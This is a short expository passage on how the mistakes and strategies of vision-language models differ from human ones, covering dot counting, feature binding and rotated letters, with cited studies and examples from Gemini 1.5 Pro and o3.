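Wrong answers can reveal differences between people and models that accuracy alone does not. People estimating at a glance and Gemini 1.5 Pro both do well with few objects and badly with many. But people's estimates of a large number of dots scatter around the true number, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's wrong counts of overlapping circles were nearly all "five".

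*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) reports that vision-language models bind an object's features together using internal indices for its position, which work regardless of what the object is. It traces binding errors to failures of these indices. People also use location to direct their attention, but human attention moves from one object to the next, whereas a model could apply its indices to all the objects at once. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) describes vision-language models as markedly worse at binding than the brain, particularly when objects are crowded or share features.

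Equal success on a task doesn't show that people and models share a mechanism. With rotated letters, people seem to turn the letter in their minds, which is why larger angles take them longer. o3 could reach nearly perfect accuracy by having a program turn the image.
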